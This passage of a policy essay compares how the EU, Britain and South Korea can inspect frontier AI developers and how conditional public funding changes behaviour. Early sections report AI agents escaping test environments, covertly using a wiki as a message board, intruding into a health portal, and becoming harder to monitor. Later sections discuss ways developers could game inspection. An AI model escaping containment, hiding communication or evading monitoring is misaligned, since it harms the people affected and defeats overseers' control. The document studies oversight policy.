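The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Others asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

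Lawyers could dispute how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and says the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one. But the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", and under the separate procedure for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request. Article 101, as adopted, allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a model, which supports Mondaq's reading. Even if the requests were not binding, ignoring one would be unwise because it would give the Commission a good reason to conduct its own evaluation of the model.

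After the summer's incidents, officials soon faced more urgent questions. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report from the company, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models.

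In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it later asked for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

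On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had asked many questions but announced no order or fine against a frontier developer.

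### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Some of the agents that caused these incidents ran on models that were not yet on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such models. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

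The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, which helps the companies' case. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of *developing* them as well as those of selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

I think the Commission needs the broader reading. Under the official's reading, officials would have no say over how Larkfield contains a dangerous test until the model had already escaped, much as the old common law acted only after a wrong had been done. If the courts accept that Article 55 includes a duty to run tests safely, the Commission could ask about Larkfield's containment beforehand. Otherwise, the EU has a gap much like the one in the American Kill Switch Act.

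The Commission also needs people who can judge the answers it gets. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders, signed by several policy groups and by researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and etailment reports that the Commission is setting up its own secure test environments. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, though apparently by agreement with the companies.

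### Britain's missing bill

Britain started with a voluntary deal. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, AI developers were supposed to submit new models to the government's AI Safety Institute before release. Computer Weekly soon cited reports that the Institute could not access some of them. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee, quoted by Wired-Gov, called on the next government to name any developer that failed to submit its models.

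In February 2024 Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for Labour, then in opposition, said that a Labour government would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one, so that developers would have to share their test data. The party's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025).

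Labour stood by the promise in its first months in power. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, describes a frontier AI bill that the government was drafting. In January 2025 ministers said they would shortly publish a consultation on binding rules. They also planned to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, but in order to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", as Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) notes. Parliament could have passed that law without giving the institute's testers any right of access to models.

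In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and described its staff as scientists, not politicians (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In July, an MP asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. The written reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), avoided the question by stating that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. There was still no bill that December, when a LabourList article blamed competing priorities.

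Meanwhile the Institute became very good at testing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, which runs the Institute, covers two years of its work. Its staff needed only minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. According to Westminster Brief, the government told the Commons in May 2026 that the Institute was one of very few bodies to have worked with all the frontier companies before release, including on Mythos.

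That record may have made a law seem less urgent, and it helped the government deflect a question about access in September. An opposition leader asked about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, and the Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the world's best-funded AI security institute and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*).

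### When Washington stopped the tests

Anthropic was one obstacle. Another was the Trump administration, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in October had at some point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the Institute had resumed its tests, including a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the Institute could again see major American models before their release.

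It is unclear when the block began, what legal basis it had, or why Washington relented. The block cannot have been complete all summer, because the Institute tested Astra around the start of September and ENISA had both Astra and Mythos 5 by the 10th. British law played no part in the tests resuming, since Parliament had passed no law that could compel them. Access presumably came back because Washington and the companies allowed it, and either could withdraw it again.

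A British statute would have helped only up to a point. Parliament could require Larkfield to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. If the US government forbade Larkfield to hand it over, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's and might not be big enough to persuade Washington to back down. The statute would at least let a minister keep an untested model off sale, which no minister can do now.

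### A cyber bill, £120 million and a letter

Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". He said the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI, including by having serious incidents and near misses identified and reported. The bill, which sets rules for essential services such as energy and water, was already in the House of Lords.

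Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply only to the victims. If an agent escaped from Larkfield and broke into a water company, the water company would have to report it but Larkfield might not. Neal Swaelens of the security firm Manifold Security argued in Infosecurity Magazine that a duty to report achieves little if nobody notices the incident. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health portal took months to come to light.

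The government was more definite about money, promising the Institute an extra £120 million on 24 October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the Institute's budget. By that estimate, the new money is worth well over a year of the Institute's existing funding. It will pay for more testers and better equipment, but the testers will still depend on the developers' consent.

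On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter, which the government published the next day. The Institute warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer. It said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would work on much more capable systems. The Institute believed that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, though it called itself highly uncertain, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also warned, as UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported, that the signs of AI improving itself may appear only after the process has started.

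Burnham took the letter seriously. He told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI out of the wrong hands.

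The Prime Minister wants other countries to agree that independent experts should check what developers do, but his plans for developers in Britain are much weaker. Developers there can still refuse such checks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* asks companies to be transparent and offers them the Institute's help with evaluation, but it doesn't mention a regulator. It promises to amend the cyber bill, but only to require a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

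One argument for starting abroad is that most frontier developers are American, and an agreement that included the United States would reach them in a way that a British law could not. But Burnham said the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it reflected poorly on the Prime Minister that he had taken so long.

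### Should the Institute become the regulator?

Campaigners have argued for years that the Institute should get legal powers. ControlAI, a group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes turning it into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. The LabourList article makes the same case. The Institute already has a team that can test frontier models, and people with those skills are scarce. A new regulator would have to compete for them with both the Institute and AI companies.

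In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from the Institute. Under the proposal, described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the Institute would provide the evidence, ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the regulator would enforce their decision. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's claims, pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service.

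One reason to separate the Institute from the regulator is that developers may tell scientists things they would not tell an enforcer. Bank supervisors rely on secrecy for much the same reason. Separation may also make errors easier to admit, because a body that has ordered a company to stop has a stake in its own test results. But developers would know that the Institute passed its findings to the regulator, so they might be just as guarded with the Institute.

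In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights suggested a third arrangement, in which one statutory body would oversee the whole AI supply chain, write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A single body would be simpler for the public to deal with, but it would be responsible for profiling and biometric data as well as biological weapons, whereas Wills wants an inspectorate to concentrate on the gravest risks.

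The Business Committee's version seems the best of these, provided that the bill gives the *Institute* a legal right of access. If Larkfield then refused to hand over its model, the Institute could report the refusal and the regulator could hold up the release. Without that right, the new regulator would have strong powers but few experts, and the Institute's experts would still need permission to examine models. The committee lists the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten weaknesses ministers must fix. It also wants the government to legislate without waiting for the G20.

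### South Korea: entry without much of a penalty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products based on it. Its safety duties fall on developers of systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold set by decree. These developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor it for incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to computation thresholds also apply to this one.

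Under Article 40, if the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint of one, it can demand material from the company or send officials to enter its offices and examine its books and documents. If the officials confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. This power of entry goes further than the EU's powers over models. But the officials need a suspicion or a complaint to act, so the Act does not create a standing inspectorate.

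The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about 0.004 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. The Act imposes fines for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative when a foreign company needs one, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. It apparently does not impose them for refusing to let an official in. A company like Larkfield could also do all its training in another country, so investigators who entered its Seoul office might find mostly sales staff.

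The ministry promised at least a year without fines, so it can start fining companies in January 2027 at the earliest. It also said it would investigate during this period only in exceptional cases, such as when people had died. The Act's first year was therefore never likely to provide much evidence of how well its investigators work.

### Powers, expertise and use

| | European Union | Britain | South Korea |
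|---|---|---|---|
| See a developer's records | Yes | Only by consent | Yes, after a suspicion or complaint |
| Test a model | Yes, and it can require access | Only by consent | No express power |
| Enter premises | For certain AI systems, not clearly for models | No | Yes, after a suspicion or complaint |
| Stop a model | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU | No | Can order a company to stop or correct a breach |
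| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | None | 30 million won |
| Expertise | Scientific panel and cybersecurity agency, with test environments on the way | An institute with three years of testing behind it | A safety institute founded in 2024 |
| Use by early December 2026 | Requests for information, with formal proceedings reportedly close | Frequent tests by agreement, with an interruption | Fines on hold until at least January 2027 |

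The EU has by far the strongest legal powers of the three and is the only one that has publicly used any against frontier developers, but it is still building the expertise to check what developers tell it. Britain has the expertise but lacks strong legal powers, as its railway inspectors did before 1889. The Institute's letter could lead to a law, as the inspectors' reports eventually did, but Burnham has so far committed only to a summit.

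The EU and Britain could help each other. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and Burnham has offered other countries the Institute's expertise. If the Commission accepted, a British researcher could in principle test Larkfield's model on its behalf, with a legal right of access that she does not have in Britain.

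## When conditions on public money change behaviour

Britain's extra £120 million pays for people to test AI models, but it gives developers no incentive to provide access. A government that buys from developers or gives them grants could create that incentive by making the money conditional on access. Whether the condition works depends on how much the developer wants the money, how burdensome compliance would be, and how likely the government is to notice a breach and stop paying.

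A simple rule combines these. A recipient complies when

p × v × F > C

F is the money at risk, and v is the share of F that is a real benefit to the recipient, which could earn something elsewhere if it lost the money. p is the probability that the funder both finds a breach and withdraws the money, and C is the cost of complying.

This simplification treats the recipient as one calculating person with no conscience or fear of embarrassment, and assumes that the recipient would lose only this funding after a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) notes that American agencies may also give a recipient time to correct a breach, reclaim money already paid, or bar it from future funding.

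### Two recipients

Thornby, an invented research institute, gets £10 million of its £12 million budget from a government research council. The council requires it to log every experiment on dangerous pathogens and show the logs to an examiner, which costs £1 million a year. If Thornby lost the grant, charities would replace about £1 million of it.

Larkfield, the invented developer, has a £40 million contract with the health ministry on condition that it runs larger biology trials and opens the results to an outside examiner. The extra trials would delay its releases, which would cost it £8 million. Without the contract, Larkfield could sell the same staff time and computing power to other customers for £34 million.

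| | Thornby | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk (F) | £10 million | £40 million |
| Share that is real benefit (v) | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Chance of discovery and withdrawal (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from a breach (p × v × F) | £4.5 million | £3 million |
| Cost of complying (C) | £1 million | £8 million |
| Does it comply? | Yes | No |

Larkfield has four times as much public money at risk as Thornby, but the threat of losing it gives Larkfield less reason to comply. Thornby would comply even if the chance of losing its grant were only 12 per cent. Larkfield would not comply even if the ministry caught every breach and always cancelled the contract, because compliance costs £8 million and the contract is worth only £6 million to it. An honest company in that position would turn the contract down, while a less honest one would sign, ignore the condition and hope to keep the contract.

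Better detection makes the most difference when the cost of complying lies between these extremes. Suppose cheaper trials cut Larkfield's cost of complying to £4 million. Complying would leave it £2 million better off than refusing the contract, but cheating would leave it £3 million better off on average, since it has an even chance of keeping the £6 million. Once the chance of losing the contract rises above two-thirds, complying pays better. A ministry could therefore get more from its examiner by making the required trials cheaper, for instance by sharing a standard method, than by sending her more often to a company that would never comply.

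A funding condition works best when the recipient depends on the money and can afford to comply. The funder must also be able to detect a breach, which requires a standard with measurable compliance, and the recipient must believe that the funder will act on a breach.

### When the funder needs the recipient

That last requirement often fails. Suppose hospitals use Larkfield's model to schedule operations, and replacing it would take a year. The examiner would spot nine breaches in ten, but ministers would cancel the contract in only one in twenty of those cases, because cancelling would harm patients. The chance that a breach loses Larkfield the contract is then 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent. If the contract's real benefit to Larkfield is £6 million, its expected loss is £270,000, which is too little to deter it.

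The ministry could keep a second supplier ready, though that is expensive, or it could threaten to withhold less money. If it withheld £5 million for a breach and let the contract continue, the hospitals would keep their software, so ministers might well carry out the threat nine times in ten. Larkfield could not make up any of the loss elsewhere, because its staff would still be busy on the ministry's work, so v is 1. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × £5 million, or about £4.05 million, which is just enough to make the £4 million trials worthwhile. Threatening an eighth of the money therefore produces an expected loss fifteen times as large as threatening all of it.

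Even a credible threat works only on companies that take the money. A developer with poor testing has the most to change, so it is more likely to refuse. The ministry may then inspect mainly developers whose practices were already good, and its contractors would look safer than the rest of the industry even if the condition had improved nothing. Levine warned of the same problem with voluntary safety schemes that admit only firms with good records. The worst developers cannot opt out of a statute so easily.

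Companies that do take the money may meet its conditions without achieving their purpose. A recipient weighs the threat of losing the money against the cost of passing the check, which can be far lower than the cost of being safe. If the ministry asks for 200 volunteers in each biology trial, Larkfield can recruit 200 and give them a task too easy to reveal whether the model helps. Victorian schools had a similar incentive to teach to the test, because the government paid them partly by examination results. A broader requirement, such as "adequate testing", is harder to game but also harder to enforce, because Larkfield can argue that almost any trial was adequate.

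### The American drinking age

In the early 1980s, American states set their own minimum drinking ages, from 18 to 21. A presidential commission found that this gave teenagers a reason to drive to a neighbouring state, drink and drive home. In January 1983, Congress declared that it "strongly encourages" every state to ban alcohol sales to people under 21 (note in the U.S. Code's *National minimum drinking age*, 2018), but it attached no money to the declaration.

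Eighteen months later, an Act of 17 July 1984 required the transportation secretary to withhold part of the federal highway money due to any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol or possess it in public. The loss was 5 per cent when South Dakota challenged the law in the Supreme Court. It rose to 10 per cent for fiscal years from October 1987, according to the U.S. Code, and has been 8 per cent since fiscal year 2012. A state that held out could not later recover money withheld after 30 September 1988.

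Every state ended up with a minimum drinking age of 21. South Dakota, which had let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, argued that the scheme's success proved it was coercive. Some states already had the higher age, and others might have adopted it anyway as people grew more worried about drunk driving, so the threat does not explain all fifty cases. But it very probably led some states to raise the age, since several were still fighting it in court in 1987.

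The rule helps explain why such a small percentage was enough. For example, a state with $100 million a year in the affected highway grants (an invented figure) stood to lose $5 million, and later $10 million, and no one else would make up the difference. Federal officials could detect a breach by reading the state's laws. They had little reason to back down, because the state would still get at least 90 per cent of its money and could go on building roads. So p and v were both close to 1, and raising the age made sense if the state valued the combined burden of lost alcohol taxes, enforcement and voter annoyance at less than $5 million.

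South Dakota in particular had reason to believe the threat. ELR's *South Dakota v. Goldschmidt* (1980), a summary of an earlier appeal, reports that the federal government withheld 10 per cent of the state's highway money for 1978 because its billboard law did not meet federal requirements. The state sued over that too and lost.

States probably also lost less by complying as more of them joined. A state that raised its drinking age alone could lose alcohol sales to its neighbours, but not once they had raised theirs. A safety condition on only one AI developer puts it in the position of a state acting alone if the condition delays its releases while its rivals carry on.

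Congress had also chosen something very easy to measure, which was what state law permitted. A state could therefore pass the law, enforce it poorly and keep its money. A condition that only required Larkfield to have a written safety framework would be just as weak.

In the drinking-age case, conditional money produced legislation because the recipients were legislatures and the condition was that they legislate. A contract with Larkfield places conditions on the company's conduct, not on the legislature. The drinking-age case is therefore good evidence that a modest, credible threat can change behaviour, but weak evidence that safety clauses in companies' contracts lead to a safety law.

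### How far Congress can push a state

Ten state attorneys general and the beer wholesalers asked the Supreme Court to strike down the drinking-age condition. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld it 7–2. The Court did not decide whether Congress could impose a national drinking age directly, because Congress could encourage states to adopt that age even if it lacked the power to impose it.

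The Court set out four requirements. The spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which judges largely defer to Congress. The condition must be unambiguous, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The condition must also relate to the purpose of the spending, and it must not breach another part of the Constitution, for example by requiring states to inflict cruel punishments.

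Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building highways. The majority replied that safe travel between states was one of the main reasons for funding highways. Judges have since been lenient about how closely a condition must relate to the purpose of the funding, and the Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for being too loosely related.

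The Court added that an offer of money could be so large that "pressure turns into compulsion", but it found no compulsion in this case. In the edited opinion published by Teaching American History, Chief Justice William Rehnquist calls the threatened loss of 5 per cent "relatively mild encouragement".

Congress later crossed that line with the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including what it already received for existing patients. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that this threat was coercive. Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head", as quoted by the UNC School of Government.

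| | Drinking age (1987) | Medicaid (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| What a state could lose | 5 per cent of certain highway grants | All federal Medicaid money |
| Size | Under 0.5 per cent of South Dakota's budget | Over 10 per cent of most states' revenue |
| What the condition asked for | A higher drinking age | What Roberts saw as a new health programme |
| Result | Upheld | Struck down |

Roberts did not say where between these figures encouragement becomes coercion. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) pointed out that few other programmes give states nearly as much money as Medicaid, so the ruling might affect few other conditions. The Supreme Court has not struck down another condition as coercive since. The law professor Eloise Pasachoff (2013) even suggested that the ruling might lead the government to enforce conditions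 more often. That would fit the rule, since a funder is more likely to carry out a small threat than a ruinous one.

A company would probably find it harder than a state to argue that the government had coerced it. The ban on coercion protects the states' own powers, and lower courts have doubted that private firms can invoke it. When a group of nursing homes argued that they depended on Medicare and Medicaid, a district judge replied that private firms always take part in those programmes voluntarily. American judges may therefore let the government put heavier financial pressure on Larkfield than on South Dakota, although Larkfield is better able to resist it because it has many other customers.

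### Conditions that follow a company home

Private recipients do have the protection of the Bill of Rights. In 2003 Congress offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, provided they did not spend the money on promoting prostitution and adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. Some organisations wanted to stay neutral, partly because they needed prostitutes to work with them on preventing infection.

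They challenged only the second condition, and won six to two in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). The Court accepted that a recipient who objects to a condition can usually just decline the money. But it distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. An organisation cannot oppose prostitution when spending a federal grant and claim to be neutral otherwise, so the required policy affected everything it said.

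The Court admitted that the line between the two kinds of condition was "hardly clear". It had earlier struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters because the ban applied even to a station that got only 1 per cent of its budget from the government. But it had let the government refuse to fund advocacy of abortion within family planning projects, since the clinics could still advocate it through separate programmes with other money.

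Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called the anti-prostitution policy a "reasonable price of admission" to a programme nobody had to join. He also argued that money is fungible, so a grant for one activity frees the recipient's own money for another, possibly one that works against the grant's purpose. The majority wanted evidence that federal money would simply replace private money, and found none. Scalia's argument matters for AI because a public grant for Larkfield's medical model could free company money for a riskier model that the grant's examiner never sees.

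The ruling concerns speech, so it does not forbid every condition that reaches beyond the funded project. Suppose an American agency gives Larkfield a grant for the medical model. The agency could almost certainly require tests of that model. It could probably also require tests of Larkfield's other models if it showed that those tests were relevant to the grant's purpose, although a demand to search the whole company might violate the Fourth Amendment. The agency could not make Larkfield adopt a policy declaring that advanced AI threatens humanity. It is less clear whether it could make Larkfield publish test results for models outside the grant, which Larkfield's lawyers would call compelled speech.

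A funding condition is most likely to survive a court challenge when the recipient can keep the funded project separate from everything else it does. But this separation weakens inspection, because Larkfield could put its government work in a small subsidiary with excellent records and develop its most dangerous model elsewhere in the company.

### Vague terms and missing signatures

The requirement of clear terms applies to companies as well as states. A federal law on pandemic aid barred states from using the money to "indirectly" offset tax cuts, and between 2022 and 2024 three appeals courts held that the ban was too unclear to enforce. A grant that required "responsible AI development" would be open to the same challenge. A grant that required 200 volunteers and the raw scores would be much safer in court, but Larkfield could satisfy that kind of requirement with an easy task.

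A condition also binds only those who agree to it. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections* (2026), a former prisoner sought damages from prison officers personally under a law tied to their prison's federal funding. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the state had accepted the money and its terms but the officers had not. It suggested that Congress could require prisons to have their staff sign agreements too. An agency that wanted to be able to penalise Larkfield's biologists or its cloud supplier directly would be wise to have them sign as well.

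Officials need authority from Congress before they add conditions to grants. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department required states and cities to certify compliance with a law on sharing immigration information to receive certain policing grants. Three federal appeals courts held that Congress had not given the department this power, and a fourth held that it had. The December 2025 order that put federal funding at risk for states with AI laws could face similar challenges, as could an agency that added safety conditions to AI grants on its own initiative.

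A recipient that wins such an argument may still wait a long time for its money. In two interim decisions on cancelled grants, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for the payments themselves probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought a challenge to the policy behind the cancellations could stay in an ordinary district court, so a recipient might need two lawsuits. Thornby could run out of cash before either lawsuit ended, while Larkfield could keep operating on income from its other customers.

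## Grants that brought inspectors: schools, police and hospitals

Thornby, the invented institute that can't survive without its grant, had many real counterparts in Victorian England. Church schools admitted government inspectors because they needed government money, and many towns hired more constables for the same reason. A century later, American hospitals and southern school districts ended at least some of their racial segregation to qualify for federal funds. The legal backing for the funding varied greatly from case to case.

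### Inspection as the price of a school grant

Until 1833, voluntary bodies, most of them religious, paid for elementary schooling in England. Parliament then voted £20,000 to help two religious societies build schools, according to *Payment by Results* (Rapple, 1994), a critical history based mainly on school inspectors' reports. In 1839 the government set up a committee to supervise the money, and by 1840 the committee had inspectors who visited schools eligible for grants.

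A school that took no grant could keep the inspectors out. Inspectors had orders not to interfere with religious teaching, discipline or management in the schools they visited. The Church of England, which ran most of the schools, also won a say in who inspected them. It had this bargaining power because the government had few other schools to fund.

Grants for training teachers followed in 1846, and grants based on attendance in 1853. By 1859 the annual bill had reached £723,115. A royal commission reported in 1861 that more children were going to school but that many still learned to read, write and do arithmetic badly. Robert Lowe, the minister responsible, wanted proof that the public was getting something for its money.

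### Payment by results

Under Lowe's Revised Code of 1862, an inspector examined the pupils one by one every year. A school could claim 4 shillings for each pupil in average daytime attendance. It could claim another 8 shillings for each child over six who had attended more than 200 sessions, but it lost 2s. 8d. for each subject (reading, writing or arithmetic) that the child failed.

A school with 100 such children could therefore earn £20 for attendance and £40 for examination results. If the children failed a quarter of their tests, the school lost £10. Managers often passed this risk on to teachers by paying them a share of the grant, so an outbreak of measles in examination week could cut a teacher's income. In 1865 an inspector named Warburton reported that during a scarlet fever epidemic, children had come to be examined with bandaged throats and peeling skin. He found one mother crying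 outside the door, worried about the little boy who had left his sickroom to take the test.

For years the reading test had to come from a book the school already used. Teachers chose a short, easy one and drilled the class until most of the children knew it by heart. In 1869 Inspector Temple described how he would tell a fluent reader to shut the book and carry on, which the child proudly did. Some inspectors began asking children to read backwards. Teachers also copied down an inspector's arithmetic questions and sent them to friends at schools he had not yet visited.

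The poet Matthew Arnold, who inspected schools for 35 years, attacked the Code before it began. He compared the inspectors to generals ordered to check the soldiers' cartridge boxes while the army marched the wrong way. In his report for 1867 he wrote that "in the game of mechanical contrivances the teachers will in the end beat us". He said children were already passing in all three subjects without really knowing how to read, write or do sums. Schools Week quotes him complaining the same year that teaching had declined in "intelligence, spirit and inventiveness".

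Arnold was hostile to the scheme, but some of his colleagues saw benefits. Every pass earned the same amount, so teachers took more trouble with the youngest children and with slower ones they had often ignored, though not with those who seemed certain to fail. Children probably got better at basic sums. Inspector Kennedy noticed that managers no longer tolerated a master whose pupils could not earn an average grant, but he wondered whether another method would have worked as well.

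The best evidence that the money itself changed the teaching comes from subjects the Code left out. Many schools gradually taught less geography, history and grammar after 1862, and teachers said they had no time for them. After the government began to pay extra for such subjects in 1867, many of these teachers made time for them.

The Code saved money at first. The annual grant fell from £813,441 in 1861 to £636,806 in 1865, a drop of more than a fifth, although attendance rose. A "merit grant" in 1882 rewarded better answers, but one inspector complained that it favoured rich schools and punished small, poor ones. From 1890 inspectors could examine as few as a third of the pupils individually, and from 1895 they could replace the yearly examination at good schools with occasional unannounced visits. Payment by results ended in 1897.

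### What the school grants caused

The grants clearly caused inspection, because schools had to accept inspection to get a grant. They also caused a good deal of bad teaching. It is much harder to credit them with the Education Act of 1870, which created elected boards to open schools where there were too few places, or with the Act of 1880, which made attendance compulsory.

Parliament passed the 1870 Act partly because the grants had left gaps. They went to areas where somebody had already raised money for a school, so a poor district without rich patrons could get nothing. W. E. Forster, who introduced the bill, presented it as a way to fill those gaps. Politicians also had other motives, since many working-class men had gained the vote in 1867. Compulsory attendance then had to wait until there were enough school places.

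The board schools set up under the 1870 Act were visited by the same inspectors, under the same code of payments, as the schools that already received grants. The historian John Hurt, whom Rapple quotes, also saw the mostly secular syllabus of 1862 as an important step towards ending the religious societies' monopoly in 1870. Both points fit the hypothesis that funding conditions prepare the way for a statute. However, the first grant came 37 years before the Act, and throughout that time defenders of church schools could point to a growing subsidised system. This fits the rival hypothesis that funding conditions delay a statute.

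### A quarter of the policeman's pay

Parliament first tried to establish police forces through legal duties. An Act of 1835 required 178 boroughs to form them, but nobody enforced it and 13 never did, according to HMIC's *The history of Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary* (2006). An Act of 1839 allowed counties to form forces, and by 1853 only half had done so. Riots in northern towns that year alarmed the public, according to UK Parliament, and most of the army was soon away in the Crimea.

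Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, proposed in 1854 to abolish the police forces of smaller boroughs, and offered no money. The boroughs objected so fiercely that this bill and a milder second version both failed. His successor, Sir George Grey, let the boroughs keep their forces and offered to cover a quarter of the pay and clothing costs of every force his inspectors certified as efficient. Grey's bill became law in 1856. The money probably helped it pass, though dropping the plan to abolish borough forces must have helped too.

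The Act required every county and borough to have a force, and provided for up to three inspectors to visit them all each year. It said little about what "efficient" meant. Hansard's *Police Counties and Boroughs Bill* records an MP, Mr Henley, warning that an inspector might decide at the end of the year that a force had been too small all along, and so cost the inhabitants their quarter. In February 1858 another MP, Mr Liddell, complained in Hansard that an inspector had refused Northumberland its certificate for just that reason. (The inspectorate's history does not list Northumberland among the counties that failed, so the inspector may have changed his mind.)

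The inspectors could not order a town to hire anyone, but the grant could make hiring worthwhile. Suppose a town spends £2,000 a year on its police and would get a quarter of its costs back if it passed inspection. If the inspector wants another £240 worth of constables, the town would spend £2,240 and get £560 back, so it would pay £320 a year less than it did without the grant. If he wants £720 worth, it would spend £2,720 and get £680 back, which leaves it £40 worse off than if it ignored him. In general, a grant of a quarter covers the cost of an improvement that adds less than a third to the town's spending.

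Devon, Shrewsbury and Sunderland enlarged their forces after an inspector's comments. The tiny county of Radnorshire appointed a second superintendent at £80 a year, plus £40 for his horse. The table gives the counts in HMIC.

| Inspection year | Forces judged inefficient |
|---|---|
| 1856–57 | 6 counties, and 63 boroughs with at least 5,000 people |
| 1860–61 | 64 in all |
| 1863–64 | 59 in all, out of 225 |
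| 1870 | 52 boroughs, of which 31 had fewer than 5,000 people |
| 1875 | 38 in all |
| 1889–90 | None |

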